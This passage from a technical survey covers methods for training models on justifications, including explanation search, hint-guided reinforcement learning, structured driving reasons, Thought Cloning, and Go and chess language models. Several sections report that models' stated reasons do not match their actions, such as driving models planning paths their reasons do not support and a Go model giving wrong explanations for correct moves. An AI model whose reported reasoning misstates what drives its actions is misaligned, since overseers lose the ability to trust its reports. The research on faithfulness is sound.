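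3. *Select.* They keep the two explanations with the highest usefulness gain, provided the gain is positive.
4. *Retrain in both directions.* The learner trains to go from the situation to the explanation and then the expert's exact probabilities. It also trains to go from the situation and the rough description to the explanation, which improves its proposals in the next round.

As the learner improves, its unaided explanations lead to better decisions, so a proposal has to be better to achieve a positive gain.

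In theory, the usefulness gain is only part of the right score. Proposals come from a learner that has seen the decision, with probability $q(z \mid x, y)$, and correcting for this gives each one a weight proportional to

$$w(z) = \underbrace{\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{\text{exponential of the usefulness gain}} \times \; \underbrace{\frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)}}_{\text{how natural the reason is without the answer}}$$

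Yang and colleagues drop the second factor because it is hard to compute. They argue that it is usually about the same for all proposals in a given situation.

An invented Go position shows what can go wrong when it isn't. The expert cuts. Under the learner's four unaided explanations, the probability of the cut is 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50, an average of 0.20. The table shows five of the learner's eight proposals, and the other three all leave the cut's probability below 0.20.

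| Proposal | Probability of the cut | Usefulness gain | Second factor | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The right move is the cut" | 0.99 | 1.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "White has one eye and no room for another if Black cuts" | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| "After the cut, White's three stones have two empty points left" | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| "The cut splits White into two groups" | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
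| "Black should protect the corner first" | 0.10 | −0.69 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Selecting by usefulness gain keeps the first two of the five proposals, but the first is pure leakage. A learner that has seen the answer writes the first proposal fifty times as often as one that hasn't, so selecting by the full weight would rank it last and keep the second and third.

In the games, the rough description provides some protection, because the learner never sees the exact probabilities it has to explain. Yang and colleagues also found that proposals that happened to quote those probabilities scored lower on average. In one example, an explanation that only restated the description had little or no gain. But a single move in Go can't be described roughly, because any description reveals the move, so anyone applying the method to Christiano's proposal would probably need to restore the second factor or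 use one of the corrections for leakage.

### Poker, dice and stacking cubes

The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win against each trained model, so lower is better. The solver scores zero. The three-player game uses a related measure. In expert iteration, the learner writes eight explanations without seeing the solver's decision, and training keeps the two that lead to decisions closest to the solver's.

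| Game | Situations | Decisions alone | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small deck | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, medium deck | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large deck | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Leduc, three players | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

With the large deck, LeAct ended up about five times closer to the solver than expert iteration did. With the two smaller decks, copying decisions without reasons worked better, perhaps because the learner could memorise the solver's table. Yang and colleagues trained each model once and reported its best round, so the small differences may not mean much.

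These models faced the same situations in testing as in training. The gains also held in new situations from Flop Hold'em, a much larger game with about a billion of them. Over 50,000 hands, LeAct beat the model trained on decisions alone by 0.06 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. In another test, the learner trained on half of the card ranks in Leduc and played with the other half. Its error was about a third of the other methods' error, but still large.

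To test whether the selection mattered, the researchers kept one explanation per situation, chosen either by usefulness gain or at random from the same proposals. Choosing by usefulness gain led to better play on the medium Leduc deck. In Liar's Dice, the score improved from 0.439 without any scoring of explanations to 0.019 after one round with it and 0.002 after two. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training, so the comparison with random choice is better evidence that selection matters.

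Keeping the expert's decision as the target mattered at least as much. LeAct scored 1.06 on the medium deck when it trained on the learner's own decision after each explanation, and 0.16 when it trained on the solver's decision. Without the solver's decision as the target, nothing corrected the learner's remaining errors, and about 94% of the explanations just repeated the solver's probabilities.

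The robotics results are mixed. In BuilderBench, a simulated robot arm stacks cubes, and the demonstrations came from three frontier language models. These demonstrations contain single actions, so the researchers scored an explanation by how closely the learner's next action matched the demonstrated one. On 26 tasks, the best of 64 attempts placed 89% of the cubes correctly after LeAct, up from 82% before, but the average attempt fell from 54% to 35%. The training seems to have made the learner's behaviour more varied, which only helps if there is a way to pick out the good attempts.

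Qwen3-8B couldn't write usable explanations of poker at first, so frontier models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) wrote the initial ones, including 2,800 training examples for the medium deck. LeAct then improved on these without further help, but it started from the kinds of reason that the stronger models gave.

People would be harder to learn from than solvers. A solver gives exact probabilities for every action and is almost never wrong, whereas a person makes one move and sometimes blunders. Plain imitation copies blunders too, but LeAct would also look for the explanation that makes the blunder seem most natural and train the learner to write it.

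### Using a human solution as a hint

When a human solution does exist, it can guide the search without becoming a target. This helps with a basic problem in reinforcement learning. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal, so every $A_i$ in the formula from *DeepSeek-R1* is zero and the learner gets no signal from that problem. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (October 2026), or RGPO, shows the learner part of a reference solution in such cases:

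1. The learner makes four attempts at each problem without help, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses them.
2. If all four fail, the next pass through the data reveals one more portion of the solution. If any succeeds, the next pass reveals one portion less.
3. When there is a hint, the learner reads it along with a previous attempt and that attempt's score, then writes new solutions.
4. A new solution is accepted only if it scores higher than all the unaided attempts.
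5. Training makes the accepted solutions more probable given the problem *without* the hint.

One example asks how many different sets of planets take exactly 12 units to colonise, given five planets that take two units each and six that take one. The learner first answered 110 because it included a case with eight of the one-unit planets. The hint was to think about the constraints, and it broke off in the middle of a word. The learner then wrote down the limits before counting and got the right answer, 100. This solution became the target, without the hint.

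The benefit depends on how much the hint raises the chance of success. If an unaided attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a guided one with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in four attempts of each kind is

$$1 - (1-p)^4 (1-s)^4$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $s = 0.3$, the chance of at least one success is 77%, compared with 8% for eight unaided attempts. Hints tend to be needed less once $p$ passes about 16%, because four unaided attempts are then more likely than not to include a success.

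Qwen2.5-3B was trained this way on mathematics problems. The table compares this method with plain reinforcement learning and with HINT, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, which also gives hints after failed attempts.

| Tests | Before training | Plain reinforcement | HINT | RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 16.1% | 19.7% | 21.8% | 26.8% |
| Other subjects (average of three) | 28.3% | 28.3% | 29.9% | 32.2% |

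LUFFY, which mixes expert reasoning traces into the training data, averaged 18.6% on mathematics, below plain reinforcement learning. CHORD also trains on expert solutions but adjusts their weight during training, and it reached 21.1%. Copying an expert's text can therefore help, but in this comparison it helped less than using the text as a hint.

A simulation in the same paper shows why accepting only successful solutions matters. Its hard problems require several correct choices in a row, and the reference solutions are always wrong about three of the eight difficult kinds of choice. Plain reinforcement learning solved none of the hard test problems. It solved 12.8% when imitation of the reference solutions was added, and also 12.8% when hints were used but every guided solution was accepted. Full RGPO solved 99.5%, after accepting only about seven guided solutions per run. These were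 enough because the same difficult choices came up in many problems.

The check covers only the final answer, as in STaR. In another accepted solution, the task was to find the smallest square number above 1 whose number of factors is also a square. The answer, 36, was right, but the argument relied on perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller factors), which are irrelevant to the question.

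The hint can be a poor explanation or no explanation at all. On puzzles about making 24 from four numbers, RGPO solved 40.0% when the hint was a program's terse record of its search. It solved 36.7% when the hint only described what was wrong with the failed attempt, such as a total that was 12 too low. A model trained on polished rewrites of such records solved 33.3%. The scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so successive scores probably differ by one puzzle.

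A reference solution could also supply rewards for individual steps, so that an attempt is rewarded for a sound beginning even if it ends badly. R1-VL, a 2025 model for problems with images, learned from rule-based rewards for each step. It scored 69.6% on the mathematics questions in MathVista, compared with 73.7% for a model trained with RGPO, but the two models' training differed in other ways. If the step rewards came from matching a human's solution, the learner's reasoning would stay closer to the human's than with hints, and it would also repeat more of the human's omissions.

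### Dependence on hints

A learner that always has a hint may learn to read the answer from it. In the RGPO simulation, a model that trained with the complete solution in view scored 1%, the chance rate, once the solution was removed. Training on the problem without the hint, as RGPO does, doesn't prevent this by itself. When the researchers kept that step but always revealed the whole solution, the model memorised the answers, solving 71% of the hard training problems and 1% of the new ones.

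RGPO therefore also relies on giving few hints. In one run, about 20% of the problems came with a hint in the second pass through the data, and about 15% did in the third. The researchers then used three kinds of prompt to test two models on MM-Math, a set of illustrated mathematics problems.

| Prompt | Always trained with full hints | RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a correct solution | 95.2% | 93.8% |
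| Problem alone | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Problem with a scrambled solution | 20.4% | 25.5% |

RGPO did better without a hint, but a scrambled solution lowered its accuracy by about 13 points, as it did for the other model. So RGPO learned more that it could use without hints, but it didn't become noticeably better at ignoring bad ones.

The right size of hint also depends on the learner. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* warns that a hint containing too much of the answer encourages memorisation, while one that contains too little, or is too unlike the learner's own reasoning, may not lead to a success. In the second case, the method has the same limit as DAIL, which can't expand a solution the learner doesn't understand.

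### Whose reasons are left

These methods keep the human's choice, but the reasons are limited to those the learner can already generate. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar search on real human decisions. The data covered more than 14,000 choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning and then predicted what share of people had chosen each option. Its reward increased as the prediction got closer to the true share.

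The reasoning did not make the predictions more accurate. The mean squared error was 0.0148 with reasoning, compared with 0.0144 for a model fine-tuned to predict the shares directly, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A weaker model with 2 billion parameters did significantly worse with reasoning than without, apparently because it couldn't calculate the average value of a gamble.

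The reasons did change with the data. Given the human choices, the model wrote mostly about average values and people's dislike of risk. When the researchers replaced these choices with those of a program that always picks the option with the higher average value, the model wrote mostly about average values. It still occasionally mentioned dislike of risk, which had no effect on the program's choices.

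None of these reasons came from the people who made the choices. Zhu and colleagues think the training mainly brings out psychological theories that the model already contains. They suggest that a model trained before anyone had developed prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, would probably not have produced it this way.

This removes much of what Christiano wanted from justifications. A comment can contain information that the move doesn't, but here the human supplies only the move. Suppose a player places a stone in a distant corner to break a ladder. A learner that knows nothing about ladders may propose that the stone "builds influence on the left side". If that sentence makes the move more probable, the search keeps it, and the learner trains on a reason the player never had. A hint could preserve more, since the human can mention the ladder in a comment,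 but the ladder enters the training data only if the learner uses the idea in its own solution.

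## Choosing the form of the justification and its place in training

A developer who has settled on a set of reasons, whether written by people or found by a search, must still choose their form and their place in training. The reasons can be free text or follow a fixed form, be complete or cut short, and come before or after the decision. The part of the model that acts may or may not rely on them. These choices affect how much the model learns from the same content.

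### Turning an explanation into a program

Free text is hard to learn from partly because the learner has to work out what each sentence implies for other cases. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, had a program do this instead. Their system, Babble Labble, was for tasks such as deciding whether a sentence in the news implies that two people are married. A person labels a sentence and gives a reason, for example that "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. The system then works as follows:

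1. A parser with 200 hand-written rule templates translates the reason into small programs that answer yes, no or nothing for any sentence. It keeps every reading of the reason that it finds.
2. A filter discards programs that get the person's own example wrong, give every example the same label or duplicate another program.
3. The remaining programs label thousands of new sentences. A statistical model combines their answers, giving less weight to programs that often conflict with the others.
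4. An ordinary classifier trains on these labels.

With 30 explanations, the marriage classifier reached an F1 score of 50.1. F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its reported cases that are real, and 100 is perfect. Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 plain labels, which gave a score of 15.9. Even 3,000 labels gave 41.8. Matching the score from 30 explanations took about 1,000 labels on one biomedical task and about 150 on another.

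These results support Christiano's claim that reasons speed up learning, but the comparison is biased towards the explanations. The programs could label thousands of extra sentences, while the ordinary classifier learned only from the labels people gave it. For one of the biomedical tasks, the explanations were also English translations of programs that other researchers had already written.

Translating the explanations accurately mattered little. Perfect translations made by hand raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8, whereas removing the filter lowered it to 31.2. Some mistranslations would even have been improvements, because people had noticed useful evidence without stating the best rule. For example, one person's reason was that "husband" came right before the first name. A program that checked for this was right 13.6% of the time, but one that checked for "husband" right before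 the second name was right 66.2% of the time.

The method needs reasons that a program can check. The parser could handle word order, distances and counts, but not "the subject of the sentence", let alone "Black's shape is thin". The annotators received a list of the expressions it supported, so they were partly adapting their wording to the parser. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) used language models for the translation step and pointed out that a more accurate parser would let people explain themselves more loosely.

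### Tying each reason to a decision

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason, and plans the car's path for the next six seconds. The paper keeps the reasons in ordinary language but restricts their content, much as a fixed template does for comments on Go moves.

Its developers found three common faults in existing driving explanations. Some advised caution without naming an action, some mentioned background conditions, such as sunny weather, that had no bearing on what the car did, and some cited events from later in the video. The annotator had seen these later events, but the model would have to act before they happened.

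The developers therefore listed 15 driving decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes. Annotators first watch the two seconds of video before the decision and note anything that could affect it. Then they watch the next six seconds, choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering, and write a reason based on the causes they noted. They have to give the most immediate cause. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, the reason for stopping is the car in front, not the light.

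People wrote only about a tenth of these annotations. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest by a similar procedure and were given the car's actual path. In both cases, the reasons came from an observer rather than the driver.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that the structured reasons scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones for cause and effect. This figure comes from GPT-5's grades of the annotations, so it doesn't measure driving performance. The driving tests compare structured reasons with no reasons, so they don't show how much the structure itself helped. The table gives the average distance in metres between the car's real path and the closest of six predicted paths. The middle column shows results for a model that learned to name its actions, such as "gentle decelerate", without explaining them.

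| Test | Path only | Actions named | Structured reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, 3 billion parameters | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes with a route, 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult scenes with a route, 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Reasons helped most in difficult scenes, where they reduced the error by about 13%. Naming the actions alone achieved about half of that reduction. For the 3-billion-parameter model, reasons reduced the error by less, and naming the actions alone achieved nearly three quarters of that reduction. So much of the benefit may come from stating what the car will do rather than why.

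In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model with reasons drove off the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Cutting the middle out of a reasoning trace

Most human justifications are too short, but model-written reasoning traces are often very long, with repeated checks and abandoned attempts. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested whether a learner needs the whole trace. They divided each trace into steps at the blank lines, kept the first and last 100 steps (200 for the larger dataset), and deleted the rest, which removed roughly 20% of the text. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

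| Learner | Number of traces | Complete | Beginning and end | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 73.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 63.9% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100,000 | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100,000 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% |

The gains from keeping both ends are small. Most of the 1.7-point gain for Qwen2.5-32B comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is equivalent to four more correct answers in 90. The safer conclusion is that the cut did not hurt performance.

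Other ways of shortening the traces had mixed results. When Hwang and colleagues removed steps with high perplexity, Qwen2.5-32B's average rose slightly, to 74.4%. Removing steps that closely resembled recent ones gave the same model an average of 73.9% but lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 63.9% to 59.9%. Keeping 200 randomly chosen steps lowered Qwen2.5-32B's average to 70.9%.

Rewriting did far more harm. Hwang and colleagues had other language models cut the reasoning to about half its length while keeping every essential step. Qwen2.5-32B's average fell to 60.1% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the editor and 49.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hwang and colleagues suspect that rewriting disrupted the reasoning's structure and wording patterns. The editors may also have introduced didactic shortcuts.

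The middle of a trace also contains substantive reasoning. Three language models classified a sample of steps from the smaller dataset and labelled 54% of the middle steps as deduction, a higher share than at either end, and another 14% as backtracking. Cutting the middle therefore works only if the learner can fill in the missing steps. With 1,000 traces, cutting the middle helped only models that already scored above about 60 to 65 on general knowledge tests. With 100,000 traces, it also helped somewhat weaker models. Cutting too much lowered accuracy.

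A less drastic option is to keep the middle of the trace but exclude it from the training signal. Hwang and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 34.5%, compared with 25.8% when the training signal included the whole trace. The gain was only 1.2 points for a version of the model that had already received further training.

Human justifications such as "Black cuts, so the corner dies" seldom contain intermediate steps that could be cut. Trimming would work better on transcripts of people thinking aloud, but even there the false starts may be worth keeping.

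### Reasons before the decision, after it, or separately

*SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models on a larger model's reasons, distinguishes three ways to combine reasons with answers. With $x$ for the situation, $z$ for the reasons and $y$ for the decision, the losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reasons first:} \quad & -\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) \\
\text{decision first:} \quad & -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y) \\
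\text{separate tasks:} \quad & -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count. For separate tasks, an instruction in the input tells the model whether to give the decision or the reasons.

If the reasons come first, the learner can use them to work out its decision, but wrong reasons can mislead it. Writing them also takes time, about 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs to plan a path. With the other two arrangements, the learner can decide without writing any reasons, so the reasons can help only by changing its parameters during training. *SCOTT* puts the reasons first because the other two arrangements don't guarantee that the reasons are faithful.

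Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found that the learner keeps most of the benefit of reasons even when they come after the decision. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote reasons for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, elementary science and simple physical comparisons. Three smaller models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) then trained on the answers, with the reasons placed and written in different ways. The table shows their average accuracy over the three sets of questions.

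| Training target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.9% |
| Reasons, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then reasons | 73.2% |
| Reasons with their words shuffled, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then reasons with their words shuffled | 72.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key words from the reasons | 74.2% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8% |

Putting reasons after the answer helped more than putting them before it, for every model and every set of questions. When they came after the answer, their order hardly mattered, and 15 key words were enough.

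In one example, the question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, and the explanation is that bodybuilders usually have more strength. To predict the word "strength" in this explanation, the network needs an internal representation that connects bodybuilders and throwing with strength, and the same representation helps it answer the question. A shuffled explanation can teach the network nearly the same connection because it contains the same words. Words that merely resemble the answer don't teach this connection, because they carry no information about why the answer fits the question.

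Wadhwa and colleagues don't claim to have established the mechanism, but their analysis of GPT-2 fits this account. They examined at which layer of the network the correct answer became probable. When reasons had followed the answers in training, 80% of the correct answers passed a probability of 0.6 by layer 32. Without reasons, this didn't happen until layer 44.

The key words came from an automatic measure of how much each word influenced the answer. On the physical comparisons, Wadhwa and colleagues also had crowd workers choose the important words. Average accuracy was 69.8% with answers alone, 73.4% with the workers' words, and 77.7% with the automatically chosen words. The workers missed many of the words that were useful to the model.

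This is some evidence for the version of Christiano's proposal in which the justification follows the move, but it comes from small models and from questions that a model can often answer from a single association. In a problem like parity, the learner needs the running totals while working out the answer, so writing them afterwards is too late. Go probably involves both kinds of learning. Training on comments about dead groups could improve how the network represents the board even if each comment follows the move, but to read a fifty-move ladder, the network may have to write out the moves first.

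A developer who puts the reasons first can still stop them from dominating the loss. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) calculates the losses for reasons and answer separately and combines them:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasons}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

If each loss is a per-token average, $\alpha = 0.5$ would give a two-token Go move the same total weight as a sixty-token comment. The model still writes its reasons first when in use.

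Putting the reasons before the answer doesn't guarantee that they determine it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured this on medical questions with four options. Before writing any reasoning, the model already assigned an average probability of 0.75 to the answer it would eventually choose. Training on another model's reasoning lowered this to 0.64, so the model was less committed in advance but still strongly favoured one answer.

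### Passing the reasons to the part that acts

In *Thought Cloning*, the model's structure makes the connection explicit. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, split the learner into a thought generator, which writes a short sentence at every time step, and an action generator, which reads that sentence and chooses what to do. For a task $m$, observations $o$, thoughts $z$ and actions $a$, the loss is

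$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \Big[\, \alpha \log \pi_{\text{thought}}(z_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, z_{<t}) + \log \pi_{\text{action}}(a_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, z_t) \Big]$$

Hu and Clune set $\alpha$ to 2, which gave thoughts double weight. They tested the method in BabyAI, a simulated maze of rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. A typical task is to put a key next to the blue ball and then pick up the green key. The agent can see at most a 7-by-7 grid of squares in front of it, so it has to explore.

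Hu and Clune took the thoughts from a hand-written program in BabyAI that solves every task, rather than from people. They translated the program's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore", and added some random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in human data. Apart from this noise, every thought was specific, came at the right moment and stated the real cause of the action. Human justifications often lack these qualities, so the experiment shows the effect of training on nearly ideal justifications.

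| Trained on | Parameters (millions) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and actions | 82.5 | 96.2% |
| Actions alone | 20.6 | 91.2% |
| Actions alone, larger network and twice the data | 83.9 | 92.7% |
| Actions alone, with both generators | 82.5 | 65.5% |

In the last row, the network still has a thought generator, but nothing trains it to write the solver's thoughts. It passes raw numbers to the action generator instead of words. The poor result shows that the extra structure doesn't help by itself, but comparing Thought Cloning with this network exaggerates the value of the thoughts. The larger network trained on actions is a fairer comparison. It failed on 7.3% of the tasks, while Thought Cloning failed on 3.8%. The advantage over plain imitation grew on tasks that were longer or more complex than those in training.

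At first, the action generator always received the solver's correct thoughts during training. In tests, the agent would get stuck on its own wrong thoughts. In one case, it repeatedly tried to pick up a blue box, starting at step 53 and continuing until it ran out of time at step 2,880. ALVINN had the same problem with steering errors. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts during training led to nonsense such as "pickup door door", but switching gradually worked. Hu and Clune found the problem by reading the agent's thoughts, which is the kind of benefit Christiano expected from justifications.

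The agent also acted on the thoughts it wrote. When Hu and Clune replaced them with the solver's, it completed almost every task, including the hardest. They could prevent nearly all instances of a forbidden action, such as picking up a ball, by stopping the agent whenever it wrote that it was going to take that action.

Alpamayo-R1 similarly uses a language model to write the reasons and a separate component to plan the path. Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the reasons and the path raised their consistency score from 0.62 to 0.85. Rewarding only the quality of the reasons lowered consistency to 0.53 and made the predicted paths slightly less accurate. But agreement doesn't prove that the path depends on the reasons, because a model can also learn to describe a path it would have taken anyway.

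Tests that change a driving model's reasons suggest that they are only weakly connected to the path it plans. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons of four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5, for example by turning a reason for moving left into a reason for moving right. The edits changed the paths much less than blanking out the camera images did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) supplied Alpamayo 1.5 with reasons for emergency braking, turning and accelerating hard in the same scene, and the model planned nearly identical paths.

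The path planner can use the camera images and the car's recent motion directly, and these may predict the path so well that the reason adds little. In BabyAI, the current thought often contains a plan that the agent can't infer from the few squares it can see. This difference may explain why a similar structure produced a strong connection in BabyAI and a weak one in the driving model.

If the path hardly depends on the reason, Alpamayo-R1 probably outperforms the path-only model largely because of what it learned from the reasons during training. That would be the same effect Wadhwa and colleagues found when reasons followed the answer.

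The reasons may also contain knowledge that the planner fails to use. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) tested ten models on rare situations such as road closures and accidents. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths but carried out all of its stated actions in only 14% of the scenarios. When a model's reasons and path disagreed, the stated actions were usually better than the path. Extracting these actions from the text and calculating the path they would produce typically improved the driving.

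In effect, they made the decision follow from the reason by construction, as Babble Labble did with its programs. This requires a reason specific enough to determine what to do. "Slow down and steer slightly left" is nearly specific enough, but "that group is dead" only rules out some moves.

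## Go and chess as tests of the proposal

Christiano used Go as his example because he expected a model to have trouble inferring dead groups and ladder breakers from moves alone. Since then, researchers have looked inside Go networks for such concepts and have trained language models to play Go and chess while explaining their moves. Both games have engines, programs that play far better than any person and can score any move. This makes results easy to measure, but it has also led researchers to take most explanations from engines instead of people.

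### Concepts in networks that never read a comment

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) asked whether Go networks that have never seen an explanation represent the ideas people use to explain moves. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

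They studied two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement. They recorded each network's internal activations for every commented position, then fitted simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from those activations whether the comment contained a particular Go term. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

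| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that keeps two groups from connecting | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary words from the same comments. This counts against the need for justifications, since both networks had formed something like these concepts without anyone naming them. The scores probably understate how much the networks represent, because reviewers often didn't mention an atari or an eye that both players could see. When a program checked the board for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98.

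The imitation network's atari result is weaker than it looks because the network's input already sorted the stones by how many empty points, or *liberties*, their group had left, and a group with one liberty is in atari. But the reinforcement network, whose input was a partial history of the game, scored slightly higher for atari.

A successful probe also doesn't show that a network uses the concept to choose its moves. Christiano mainly claimed that reasons would make learning faster, not that learning would be impossible without them, and the imitation network had more than 30 million positions to learn from, at about 150 moves per game. Tomlin and colleagues suggested using the comments as an extra training signal for Go programs but left this to future work.

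### LoGos and its engine-written analysis

LoGos is a language model that plays Go and explains its moves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, built versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters in five steps:

1. They sampled 10 million positions from more than 5 million games by professionals and top amateurs. KataGo, an open-source engine, analysed each position.
2. A program wrote the analysis into a four-step template. The text identifies the player to move, works through several candidate moves with their likely continuations and win rates, picks the best one, and then states the answer in a fixed format.
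3. The researchers also collected 100,000 comments from game analyses by professionals and top amateurs, and filtered out irrelevant ones such as greetings.
4. They fine-tuned the model on both sets of Go data, mixed with long reasoning traces about mathematics, code and other subjects.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 free-form analyses of each position. The reward depended on KataGo's ranking of the chosen move and on how accurately the model estimated its win rate.

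The main test had 1,000 positions and counted any of KataGo's listed candidate moves as correct, not just the top-ranked one. A KataGo network that imitates beginners scored 67.4%, and one that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%. LoGos scored between 60% and 70% after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raised this to 88.1% for the smaller version and 88.6% for the larger one.

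Ma and colleagues then repeated the training with the smaller model, replacing the template with the next move alone. Accuracy stalled below 50%, compared with 88% when the template was used. Models trained by reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on Go never reached the beginner's score either.

This is a very large effect, and it fits Christiano's idea that a move by itself gives a learner too little information. But the template changes two things at once, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The template contains much more information about each position. One printed example has three candidate moves, each followed by eight more moves and a win rate. The template also shows the model what a written analysis of a Go position looks like, and the reinforcement stage then required such an analysis.

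More importantly for the proposal, an engine supplied the template's content. The human comments made up about 1% of the Go examples, and LoGos might play just as well without them. The researchers varied the reward, the amount of Go data, the board description and the starting model, but they did not train LoGos without the comments.

The comments probably taught LoGos its Go vocabulary. The model used many Go terms even though the reward did not depend on them, and the researchers attribute this to the commentary data.

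### Good moves with poor explanations

Strong amateur players rated 226 of LoGos's answers, judging the move and its explanation separately.

| Explanation | Move correct | Move incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

About 96% of the moves were correct (218 of 226), but only about 55% of the explanations were (125 of 226). Some incorrect explanations misused a term, such as "star point" for D17, when the star point is the neighbouring D16. Ambiguous explanations included platitudes such as "establishing strong positional influence."

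Christiano hoped that people could find a program's mistakes by reading its justifications. In these ratings, 37 of the 40 incorrect explanations came with correct moves, so checking the moves with incorrect explanations would have turned up few mistakes. Moves were correct 97% of the time when the explanation was correct and 93% when the explanation was incorrect. With only eight incorrect moves in the sample, that difference could easily be due to chance.

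### Bare moves did better in a chess experiment

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) got a result in chess that was nearly the opposite of the one for LoGos. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different 15-million-token data mixes, then trained every copy with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the models chose moves afterwards. A rank of 1 means the best legal move in the position, and 0 the worst.

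| Data added to the mix | Legal moves | Average rank of legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best move alone | 93% | 0.71 |
| Best line for both sides, then the change in the engine's score | 85% | 0.63 |
| Explanations that language models wrote for an engine's line | 71% | 0.54 |
| An engine's search, written out in sentences | 67% | 0.53 |

The written-out search resembles the LoGos template, but it gave the worst results here. The fixed token budget may explain much of this. A bare move takes about four tokens and a written-out search takes hundreds, so the same budget covers far more positions when the target is just the move. In the LoGos experiment, the short target replaced the long one, so the model trained on bare moves saw far less text. Both results make sense if a model learns more per position, but less per token, from written analysis than from bare moves.

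The wording of the search also contributed little. After training on this text, a small model gave 71% of the tokens in new examples a probability above 0.995, compared with 29% for bare moves, so it had almost nothing left to learn from most of the text.

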